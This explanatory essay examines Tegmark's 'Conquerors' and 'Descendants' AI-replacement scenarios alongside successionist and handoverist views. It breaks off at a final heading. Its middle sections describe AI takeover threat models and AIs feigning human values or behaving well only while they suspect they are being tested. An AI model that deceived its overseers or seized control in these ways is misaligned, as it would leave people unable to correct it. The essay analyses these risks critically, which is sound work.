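# "Conquerors" and "Descendants": Max Tegmark's two scenarios of AI replacing humanity

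## What are Tegmark's twelve scenarios, and what happens in "Conquerors"?

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a popular science book about what might happen to humanity once machines become more intelligent than people. Its fifth chapter describes twelve possible futures, which Tegmark calls aftermath scenarios. AI replaces humanity in two of them. In "Conquerors" it kills everyone, and in "Descendants" humans come to regard the machines as their children and die out slowly and comfortably.

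Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who first became known for his work in cosmology. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to keep powerful technologies, especially AI, from doing large-scale harm. The title of his book *Life 3.0* comes from his division of life into three stages. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, can't redesign its body or its behaviour during its lifetime, so both change only through evolution. Humans are Life 2.0. They can learn languages and trades that aren't encoded in their genes, but they can change their bodies only slightly. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist on Earth, could redesign its own hardware as well as its software.

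The scenarios concern superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level. Tegmark's account of how it could arise comes from the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than humans at all such tasks could design a still better machine, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. If an AI's capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability it already has, it doubles at regular intervals. With doublings every few hours or days, a single system could get far ahead of the others before anybody had time to react, whereas an explosion that took years or decades would more likely leave several powers in balance.

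At the end of chapter 4 Tegmark calls "what will happen" a trick question. He says it would make sense to ask it if a far more advanced alien civilisation were on its way, since humans would probably have no say. But humans are building AI, so they have a great deal of influence over the outcome. He would rather ask what should happen, and he thinks that people who do not know what they want are unlikely to get it. Chapter 5 therefore opens with questions for the reader, such as whether there should be superintelligence at all and whether humans should still exist. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which the institute published on its website when the book came out, listed the twelve futures and invited readers to send in their own preferences.

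Wanting a future doesn't guarantee getting it. Tegmark acknowledges this later in the chapter, where he points out that no reasonable leader wants a global nuclear war but that one could still start by accident.

The chapter's closing summary sorts the scenarios by what becomes of superintelligence and of humanity.

| Outcome | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and humans coexist | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, minds copied into computers and superintelligences live side by side under property rights |
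| | Benevolent dictator | One AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Protector god | A hidden AI looks after human happiness and lets people feel in control |
| | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions, for good or ill |
| | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| Something stops superintelligence | Gatekeeper | A single superintelligence interferes only to prevent another |
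| | Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and share a guaranteed income, so nobody has an incentive to build one |
| | 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research |
| | Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish |
| Humanity dies out | Conquerors | AI takes control and kills all humans |
| | Descendants | AI replaces humans gradually and kindly |
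| | Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means, and nothing replaces them |

The scenarios are less distinct than they look in a table, because one can turn into another. The AI in "Enslaved god" can break out. In "Libertarian utopia", Tegmark notes, well-fed and well-entertained people might have so few children that humans disappear within a few millennia, so a friendly scenario could also end in extinction.

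### Why and how an AI might kill everyone

A conqueror's reasons might be too complicated for humans to understand, but Tegmark lists some simple ones. The AI could see people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Even an AI with nothing against humans could object to the thousands of hydrogen bombs they keep on hair-trigger alert. Elsewhere in the chapter, Tegmark calculates that if the chance of an accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, which gives an AI with long-term plans a reason to care. He thinks the real annual risk is probably higher. The AI might also disapprove of how humans manage the planet, because they are causing the greatest mass extinction since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Or it might decide that so many people would fight an AI takeover that leaving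 them alive is not worth the risk.

Several of these are better reasons for disarming humanity than for killing it. An AI strong enough to exterminate everyone could presumably take the bombs away instead. In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, the AI keeps some humans alive and, by his account, gives up very little to do so. The resistance argument has the same weakness, because rebels pose less of a threat to a stronger AI. The remaining argument, waste of resources, is the one later writers have relied on most.

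Tegmark thinks people would probably not understand the AI's method of getting rid of them until it was too late. He imagines a group of elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the newly evolved humans might one day wipe them out. The elephants see no motive, because they pose no threat to humans. They could hardly guess that people would smuggle tusks around the world to carve into status symbols, when plastic works better and costs much less. They also cannot see how creatures so much smaller and weaker would do it, because they have no experience of poisoned water or supersonic bullets. By Tegmark's count, humans have since driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct and killed the vast majority of the other three. He expects "not a battle but a slaughter" when the gap in intelligence is large enough, and says people can fight back and win in films like *The Terminator* only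 because the machines are not much smarter than they are.

The elephant analogy supports the claim that a weaker mind cannot foresee what a stronger one will do well, but it is less convincing as a forecast of conquest. Palaeontologists still argue about how much hunting and climate change each contributed to the decline of mammoths and their relatives. The people who killed elephants mostly wanted ivory, meat or land, and hardly anyone was trying to wipe out the species.

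### How bad would it be?

Tegmark next argues that killing all humans would be much more than "10% worse" than killing 90% of them. With about eight billion people alive, the immediate difference is 8 billion deaths instead of 7.2 billion. But survivors could have children, so the victims of extinction also include everyone who would otherwise have lived later, perhaps for billions of years and on billions of trillions of planets. He allows that extinction may seem somewhat less horrible to people whose religion holds that humans go to heaven anyway.

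The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a very similar argument at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believes most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so history up to now may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Tegmark applies the same reasoning to the cosmos instead of the Earth, which makes the numbers vastly larger.

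Both versions count people who do not exist yet. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody will answer that people who never exist lose nothing. On that view, the last 10% of deaths are terrible for those who die, but the empty planets add nothing to the loss. Another gap matters more for "Conquerors". On this argument, extinction destroys a long future worth having. If the machines had such a future themselves, it is not obvious that all of it would be lost.

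A lot depends on what the conquerors are like. They might build something sophisticated that humans would admire, or they might want something pathetically banal. Tegmark reports that some people are so angry at how humans treat each other and other animals that they hope something more intelligent and deserving will replace us. Successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, is closely related to this hope. To express these people's view, Tegmark quotes Agent Smith, the AI in *The Matrix* who calls human beings a disease. He then asks whether replacing us would really turn out better. He argues that greater power does not make a civilisation ethically superior, and adds that the idea that might makes right has fallen out of favour and people now widely associate it with fascism.

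### Paper clips and a radio message

His first example of banality is the paper-clip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003 as a deliberately silly example. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips turns as many of the Earth's atoms as possible into paper clips and then expands its factories into space. It has nothing against humans but kills them because it needs their atoms.

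An AI's goal is independent of its intelligence, if intelligence means how good something is at achieving whatever goal it has. Tegmark illustrates this with losing chess, a variant in which each side tries to lose. Computers that compete at it are about as smart as those that play to win. Humans find the wish to lose at chess stupid only because evolution made them want to win and survive, and an AI may not want those things.

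The other case is Tegmark's adaptation of a story from *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Astronomers receive a radio message from an alien civilisation that contains a computer program. When people run it, it turns out to be a self-improving AI, which takes over the world. Nobody knows its ultimate goal. It soon covers the planets and asteroids with factories and supercomputers and builds a Dyson sphere, a shell around the Sun that captures all its energy, to power radio antennas the size of the solar system. Humanity dies out, though the last people alive at least believe that the machine is doing something magnificent. The antennas exist only to rebroadcast the message, which is a computer virus that somebody created billions of years ago as a sick joke. It has long outlived its makers and spreads at the speed of light, leaving dead civilisations behind it.

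I think the second story is more useful for anyone tempted to welcome a conqueror. Paper clips are obviously pointless, but the radio virus builds exactly the sort of thing people expect from an advanced civilisation, and the dying humans draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Where the extinction argument stands now

Tegmark presented "Conquerors" in 2017 as one of twelve possibilities, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in Berkeley, expect something like it to happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers train a huge network until it performs well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and that nobody can reliably tell what goals it will end up with. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals its makers never intended. It would have uses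 for the matter and energy that humans live on, and a reason to stop humans from building a rival. They want an international halt to work on superintelligence.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) collect the views of many experts and call this family of arguments the extinction doctrine. Their "replacement doctrine" is about AI taking over human jobs, not the end of humanity. The steps are much the same. Developers build superintelligence before they know how to make it act on their goals, it defeats every attempt to control it, and nobody can undo the mistake. Most goals need energy and computing infrastructure, so at some point the AI diverts resources that people need to live. Unlike Tegmark's conqueror, which had opinions about humanity's bombs and its treatment of the planet, this AI needs no opinion of humans, which brings the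 argument closer to the paper clip example.

Amadori and colleagues also describe a gradual route that "Conquerors" leaves out. Companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and because they fear falling behind competitors who do. Eventually the systems are so embedded in infrastructure that nobody dares to switch them off. Humanity may still end up powerless or extinct, even though no attack takes place.

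Sceptics used to answer mainly that all this was far away. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held that human-level AI would take years if not decades, but progress in 2026 has weakened that answer. A newer objection is to the probabilities that researchers give. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Shendruk (2026) replied in *Stop trusting the extinction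 math* that no data support such percentages and that they make a wild claim sound scientific. (She also gives the time frame of the Anthropic estimate as "by 2030" rather than the next decade.) She is right that these are personal judgements, which is a reason to distrust the 10% figure, but this does not show which step of the argument fails.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on this question, which covered 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so the figure can't be explained by worried respondents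 alone. But the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to "Conquerors". AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ in 2025.

Later surveys have mostly asked different questions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. Some 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate them. The experts fell into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. About 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and 35% believed that humans can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Anyone who holds either belief has little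 reason to fear a conqueror, because each contradicts a step in the argument. The sample is small, though, and Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about safety research.

According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is an answer from people building AI to Tegmark's question about what should happen.

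## What happens in "Descendants", and how far does it differ from "Conquerors"?

"Descendants" also ends with no humans alive, but nobody kills them. Its idea of AIs as humanity's children comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose story about the alien radio message Tegmark adapted for "Conquerors".

### Moravec's mind children

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, argued that machines would match human intelligence within forty years, by about 2028. He expected them to keep improving and reproducing until they spread through the universe. Humans would benefit from the machines' work for a while. Then, in a passage Tegmark quotes, the machines would seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

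Moravec called the machines children because they would inherit human culture. Humans pass on culture as well as genes, and culture has evolved much faster since the invention of printing. Once machines can carry it forward by themselves, it no longer needs human bodies, and the human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny", in his words. He compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns that still needed constant parental care. He called the world that would follow "postbiological" and looked forward to it.

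How comforting this is depends on how closely the machines resemble their human parents, and Moravec gave differing accounts of that. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, robots begin as perfect slaves, make more and more decisions for themselves and slowly develop "purposes of their own", while people become unable to do without them. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) instead described machines that learn human skills and "share our goals and values". Real children do some of both, but people would want to know which to expect before leaving the planet to machines.

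*Robot* also predicted that many people would upload themselves into computers in a bid for immortality, an idea that has recently come back. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousnesses instead. The story is one unnamed guest's paraphrase, so it is poor evidence of how common the view is. The host was also using uploading to mean living for ever, since an upload would supposedly be the same person, whereas Moravec meant mind children to be heirs, separate from the people who made them.

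### The robot child and the one-child policy

In Tegmark's version, the AIs offer every human an adorable robot child with superb social skills. It learns from its human parents, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. Meanwhile, a global one-child policy gradually reduces the number of humans. The AIs treat people so well, right up to the end, that the people consider themselves the luckiest generation ever. They feel happy and proud of the machines, as parents can when a child achieves what they could only dream of, even if they won't live to see it all. Tegmark adds that people are already used to the idea that they and everyone they know will die, so the only change would be who their heirs are.

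Tegmark doesn't explain who makes the one-child policy or what happens to people who break it. This is a large gap, because the scenario's whole appeal is its kindness. In his "Benevolent dictator" scenario, where the AI also limits births, some groups resent the limit because they want as many children as they like. China enforced its own one-child policy partly through forced abortions and sterilisations. A superintelligence could presumably persuade people instead of forcing them, but it would be so much more persuasive than they are that their consent might not mean much.

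Tegmark suggests that the policy may be unnecessary because, as in "Libertarian utopia", falling birthrates alone could end humanity. He borrows an example from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain, in which people called Vites live almost entirely in virtual reality while a computer system feeds and washes their bodies. They seem to have no interest in physical children, so they die out when their bodies die.

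To illustrate the timescale, suppose there are 8 billion people, every couple has exactly one child and a generation lasts 30 years. Each generation is then half the size of the one before, so after *n* generations there are 8 billion ÷ 2ⁿ people.

| Generations | Years | People in that generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 10 | 300 | 7.8 million |
| 20 | 600 | about 7,600 |
| 30 | 900 | 7 |
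| 33 | 990 | fewer than 1 |

Humanity is gone after about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Without a policy, it would take longer. If women averaged 1.4 children, roughly the rate in Japan when Tegmark was writing, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the last and extinction would take around 1,700 years.

These averages hide differences in birthrate between groups, which are a problem for the voluntary route. The Amish commonly have six or seven children and avoid much of modern technology, so they are unlikely to become Vites. As everyone else dwindled, they would make up a growing share of the population, and eventually the total would start to rise again. Unless such groups changed their habits, complete extinction would therefore probably require the one-child policy and some way of enforcing it.

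### Are the two scenarios "remarkably similar"?

Tegmark concedes that people may feel very differently about the two scenarios, but he calls them "remarkably similar in the grand scheme of things". Over the billions of years ahead, he argues, they differ only in how the last humans live and what they believe will happen once they are gone. If an AI civilisation lasts a billion years, a 1,000-year phase-out takes up one millionth of that time, and there are no humans in either scenario for the rest of it.

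His argument about the badness of extinction also applies to "Descendants", since the people who would otherwise have lived later never live in that scenario either. The slow exit does add some lives. With one child per couple, the later generations number 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on, for a total of just under 8 billion extra people. This is tiny compared with the number who might have lived on other planets.

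But if people who never exist lose nothing, nearly everything that matters happens in those 1,000 years, even though they are only a millionth of the time. On this view the two scenarios are close to opposites, because in "Conquerors" AI kills 8 billion people who want to live, while in "Descendants" it gives the same 8 billion the best lives anyone has ever had.

Even someone who takes the cosmic view has to ask what the AIs do with the billion years. There are four possibilities.

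| | The AI's later goals are worthy | The AI's later goals are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI treats the last humans well** | "Descendants" as its supporters imagine it | Happy humans die out, then the AI makes paper clips |
| **The AI treats the last humans badly** | The AI kills everyone, then builds a civilisation we would have admired | The AI kills everyone, then makes paper clips |

How kindly the AI treats the last humans makes almost no difference over a billion years, but whether its later goals are worthy matters enormously. Tegmark's claim that the two scenarios barely differ over that time therefore holds only if kind treatment is unrelated to the AI's later goals. If kind AIs are more likely to have worthy goals, "Descendants" has better long-term prospects than "Conquerors".

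Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people start out thinking the AI's goals are equally likely to be worthy or worthless. An AI with worthy goals would treat them well 90% of the time, and one with worthless goals 30% of the time. If the AI treats them well, the chance that its goals are worthy rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If it attacks, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. But if an AI with worthless goals would also treat people well 90% of the time, to disguise its goals, then Tegmark is right, because the chance stays at 50% whether the AI treats them well or attacks.

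Being kind might be little trouble for an AI with worthless goals. It could build its factories on other planets while people enjoyed themselves on Earth, and even a complete standstill of 1,000 years would lose it only a millionth of its time. But an AI that can easily overpower humanity gains nothing from being liked. Pretending is most useful early on, while humans can still switch the AI off. Five hundred years of kindness from an AI that could have killed everyone in the first week would be quite good evidence that it meant well, so Tegmark's claim is too strong as he states it. Unfortunately, people would have to decide whether to accept the arrangement at the start, when they had only weak evidence.

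### Would there be anybody there?

Tegmark expects some critics to object that AIs lack consciousness and so can't count as descendants. Religious critics may say the same about souls, or feel that building conscious machines is playing God. By consciousness he means subjective experience, that is, whether it feels like something to be the machine. He takes this objection seriously, arguing that without experience there can be no happiness, beauty or purpose, and that handing the universe to machines we wrongly believe to be conscious would be "the ultimate zombie apocalypse". If the machines feel nothing, "Descendants" leaves the universe as empty as "Conquerors" does, even if the machines' goals are worthy.

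Defenders of the scenario can reply that a machine might well be conscious. Tegmark agrees, because he regards consciousness as the way information feels when a system processes it in certain complex ways, whatever the system is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan support this with a thought experiment that Tegmark describes. A person's brain circuits are replaced, a few at a time, with digital parts that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour cannot change. If experience disappeared during the replacement, the person might lose the upper half of their visual field and still insist that they could see everything as before. That would be so strange that it seems easier to believe the experience would survive.

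The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi disagrees. On his integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system are connected into a whole. Today's computers are connected in the wrong way, so a computer could simulate a brain perfectly and feel nothing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected that the theory gives very high scores to some simple networks of logic gates, which he thinks are obviously not conscious, and Tononi replied that such networks would be conscious.

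Even if Chalmers and Shanahan are right, their argument covers only copies of human brains, and a robot child designed from scratch to be adorable is not one. A careful defender would want a tested theory of consciousness before the phase-out began, and Tegmark explains how such a test could work. A scanner measures your brain activity, and a program uses the theory to predict which information in your brain you are aware of. If the program predicts that you are unaware of your mother while you are thinking about her, the theory is wrong. A theory that kept passing would be credible for human brains, but applying it to robots would still be a leap, because people can check its predictions only against their own experience.

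### Are the children pretending?

The robot children appear to have absorbed human values, but Tegmark asks how anyone could be sure. They might be playing along and postponing other goals, such as making paper clips, until all the humans have died happy. Human affections are easy to manipulate, so an AI with almost any goals could get people to love it. He argues that the robots would be tricking people merely by talking to them, since they would have to seem much stupider and slower than they are.

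That last point is weak, since adults use simple words with toddlers and nobody calls it deceit. The worry about hidden goals is much more serious, and answering it takes evidence beyond good behaviour. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on people's ability to audit them before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The report also describes how this oversight could get worse as AI becomes more capable. An AI that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for that reason, so good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. The same doubt weakens the case for trusting centuries of kindness, since an AI could keep behaving well for as long as it suspected it was still being tested.

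Things could go wrong at home even without deception. Tegmark imagines a family with a robot baby and a human baby, and compares the human baby to a puppy raised alongside a human baby today. The two are equally cute at first, but the parents soon take the less intelligent one less seriously, and it ends up on a leash. Treating a human child this way is hard to reconcile with the promise that people will be treated exquisitely until the end.

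Parents have never had guarantees about how their children will turn out. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes the science fiction writer David Brin, who points out that every human generation creates new minds that start out less intelligent than their makers. The page concludes that people need to understand how to make good people and good societies, as parents always have. But human babies are born with human emotions and take about twenty years to grow up. Tegmark notes that an AI might go from too stupid to understand our goals to too powerful to let us change its goals within days or hours, which would leave its parents very little time to bring it up.

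### Who enforces the promise?

Even if the children are conscious and sincere, humans would have to rely on them to keep their word. Tegmark compares this to writing a will for what future generations should do with humanity's estate, except that no humans will be around to enforce it. A defender could answer that courts enforce wills after people die, and that several independent AIs could similarly hold one another to the agreement, though only as long as most of them still wanted to honour it.

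The AIs in "Descendants" might not keep the goals we give them. Tegmark divides the problem of giving an AI our goals into three parts: getting it to learn them, adopt them and retain them. Retaining them matters most once humans are gone. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would protect its own goals, because it would achieve less of what it wants now if its goals changed. Tegmark is not convinced, because an AI may discover that its goal makes no sense as it understands the world better. He gives the example of an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, and which then finds out that there are no souls.

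He also asks readers to imagine that ants had built them to help make bigger and better anthills. He asks whether a person with human intelligence would spend the rest of their life on anthills or find a way round the urge. Genes drive humans to reproduce, but humans already use birth control to avoid it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil speculates that AIs will respect humans for having created them, and Tegmark replies that humans show no such gratitude to their DNA.

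Some researchers hope to build AIs that let people switch them off and correct their goals. That could help during the phase-out, but not afterwards, when nobody is left to correct them.

A defender's best reply may be that we should not want perfect obedience. Tegmark himself doubts that we would want people from 1,500 years ago to have much say in how the world is run today, and he compares our hopes for superintelligence to a four-year-old's plan to grow up and live in a gingerbread house. Human descendants would change their values too, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the machines to keep our opinions for ever, but it does not help if they drift towards something worthless, in which case their earlier sincerity would make no difference.

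### "Zookeeper"

Tegmark writes that it may seem a bit sad that there can be no humans left, even with the most wonderful descendants. For readers who want to keep at least some humans, he offers "Zookeeper", in which an all-powerful AI keeps a breeding population for much the same reasons that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. The AI would provide food, safety and just enough variety to make the humans interesting to watch. Tegmark warns that their lives would be less fulfilling than they could be, because zoos aim to please their human visitors more than the pandas.

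A friendly AI could also end up keeping humans in a zoo. Its designers might have told it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy while it improved itself. It does so by confining them to a sort of happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth and the cosmos for other things. Humanity survives, but these people are far less free than the last generations in "Descendants" and may well be less happy.

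Comparing "Descendants" with "Zookeeper" also makes it unclear why the robot children need a one-child policy if they really love their parents. An AI that can pamper 8 billion people could surely look after a few million of them indefinitely, in better conditions than a zoo.

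## Who says that AI should succeed humanity, and in what words?

People who want AI to take over, and people who fear that it will, talk about "successionism" and "worthy successors", and since the autumn of 2026 also about "handover". Hardly any of them use the names "Conquerors" and "Descendants", which appear mostly in summaries and reviews of *Life 3.0*.

Tegmark's book doesn't support the credit he sometimes gets for the idea, including from Shapiro in November 2026. "Descendants" is one of the book's twelve futures. Tegmark quotes Moravec for its central image, then raises serious doubts about whether the machines would be conscious, sincere or faithful to their promises. The idea is also much older than Moravec. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler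 was against it and recommended destroying every machine.

### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

Tegmark supplied the best-known story in the modern debate. In chapter 1 he describes a party in Napa Valley in July 2015, where Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued about AI into the early hours. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how he could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "speciesist" for treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

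Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013 instead. Tegmark, who was there, dates it to 2015, which is probably right, though the two friends disagreed so much that they may well have had the argument more than once. Tegmark was not a neutral witness, because Musk had given his institute $10 million for research earlier in 2015.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous as a charge against people who disregard the suffering of animals. Singer's charge depends on animals being able to suffer. Page's version seems to require that machines can feel something too, but according to Tegmark, Page had told people at dinner that the question of machine consciousness was a red herring.

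Tegmark calls Page's position digital utopianism. It is vaguer than "Descendants" because it is about freedom for machines and leaves open what happens to humans. If humans kept their property and safety, the result would look like "Libertarian utopia". If they didn't, it could be either of the two replacement scenarios.

### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 a movement with similar views formed online. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Based Beff Jezos and called it effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". He has described it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. In practice, e/acc means developing AI as fast as possible.

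Verdon wrote that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he does not care whether intelligence runs on cells or on chips. He is indifferent to human extinction rather than wishing for it. But someone who cares only about the growth of intelligence has no reason to prefer "Descendants" to "Conquerors", or to object to the paper-clip maximiser, since it is also extremely intelligent.

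Many people who took up the "e/acc" label seem to have meant something much milder, so using it doesn't prove that someone supports replacement. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. But he also insists there that humans will always be the masters of technology, and adds: "We are not victims, we are conquerors." He means that humans are the conquerors, whereas in Tegmark's scenario the machines are.

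### Worthy successors

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran an essay about "Cheerful Apocalyptics", people in AI who are untroubled by the thought that it might replace us. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, had already gone further and proposed a goal. He uses "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humanity should want it to take over, and in September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium about it at the New York Academy of Sciences.

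The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the event and wrote about it for Vox in May 2026. One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that most of the audience disagreed with him, which would probably not happen anywhere else in the country. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Musk's xAI and think tanks that shape US policy, and Samuel concluded that the belief that AI should succeed humanity was not fringe. Attendance is weak evidence of that, since Carson attended and disagreed. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot find out what most of the other attendees believe.

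Her definition of successionists, which the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, goes further than the belief that AI is our rightful heir. Her successionists want to hand the world over to AI even if humans go extinct. They also think it is wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values, which most AI companies say they are trying to do.

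That last belief separates them from the parents in "Descendants". Tegmark's robot children adopt human values, which is a large part of why people are proud of them, whereas these successionists would rather have heirs who are free to find better values than ours. The definition also doesn't specify how humans would be replaced. Faggella's term likewise describes what the successor should be like, but not how it should treat the people it succeeds. Most successionists would presumably prefer that humans be replaced gently, but they need a separate argument for that.

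Some successionists openly accept human extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are "an intermediary step. A bootloader, if you will." Teslo, a scientist and writer who had just moved to San Francisco, also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She doesn't think the position is common.

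### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, then hands over control to it. Musk used the image long before Davis did. In 2014 he posted: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this unfortunately looked increasingly probable.

On 5 October 2026 Musk returned to the idea in a different tone, writing on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought Musk had finally made his endgame clear. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of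 strategic futures, read it as a claim that humanity is building its successor species. Teslo's milder reading is that Musk seems to have made peace with the possibility.

Taken literally, Musk's post is about what would count as success, and he does not say in it that humans have to die. He has also described other futures recently. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) writes that he still expects superintelligence to turn people into something "like pet Labradors", which is closer to "Zookeeper" than to either replacement scenario. He has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up. So Marcus and Miller are too confident about a single sentence. But "great" is an odd word for an outcome he once hoped to avoid, and the sentence is much closer to what Page was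 saying in 2015 than to what Musk was saying then.

### Handing over control without dying out

Handoverism is the view that humanity will or should choose to give control of its future to AI. The essayist Scott Alexander defended it in "Against Against Handover" in October 2026, and the term spread in November through Teslo's essay and a widely read post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley.

Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* that Alexander's essay separates handoverism from successionism. A successionist thinks AI should rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests, and Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes this. A handoverist still puts human interests first but thinks aligned AIs might serve those interests best by being in charge.

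Alexander describes five versions, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". Teslo thinks he favours the one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". She thinks the most concrete account of a handover is in *AI 2040*, a plan by several well-known AI safety researchers.

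The closest of Tegmark's twelve futures to this is "Benevolent dictator", in which one AI runs society and most people approve. Humanity doesn't have to die out, but the handover could still lead to "Descendants". Tegmark's dictator already limits births, and people who had given up all control could not overrule an AI that later decided on one child per couple, then none.

Some handoverists are enthusiastic, and others see no alternative. A man at one of the big AI companies told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and that it was much better than everybody dying. Teslo objects that it's hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

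She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. She bases this on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, not a survey, so it may reflect whom she met as much as the field. The estimate also seems to include people who are resigned to AI succession but don't support it. Williams (2026) omits this distinction in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, citing the same figure as the share who support handover.

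### What Amodei denied

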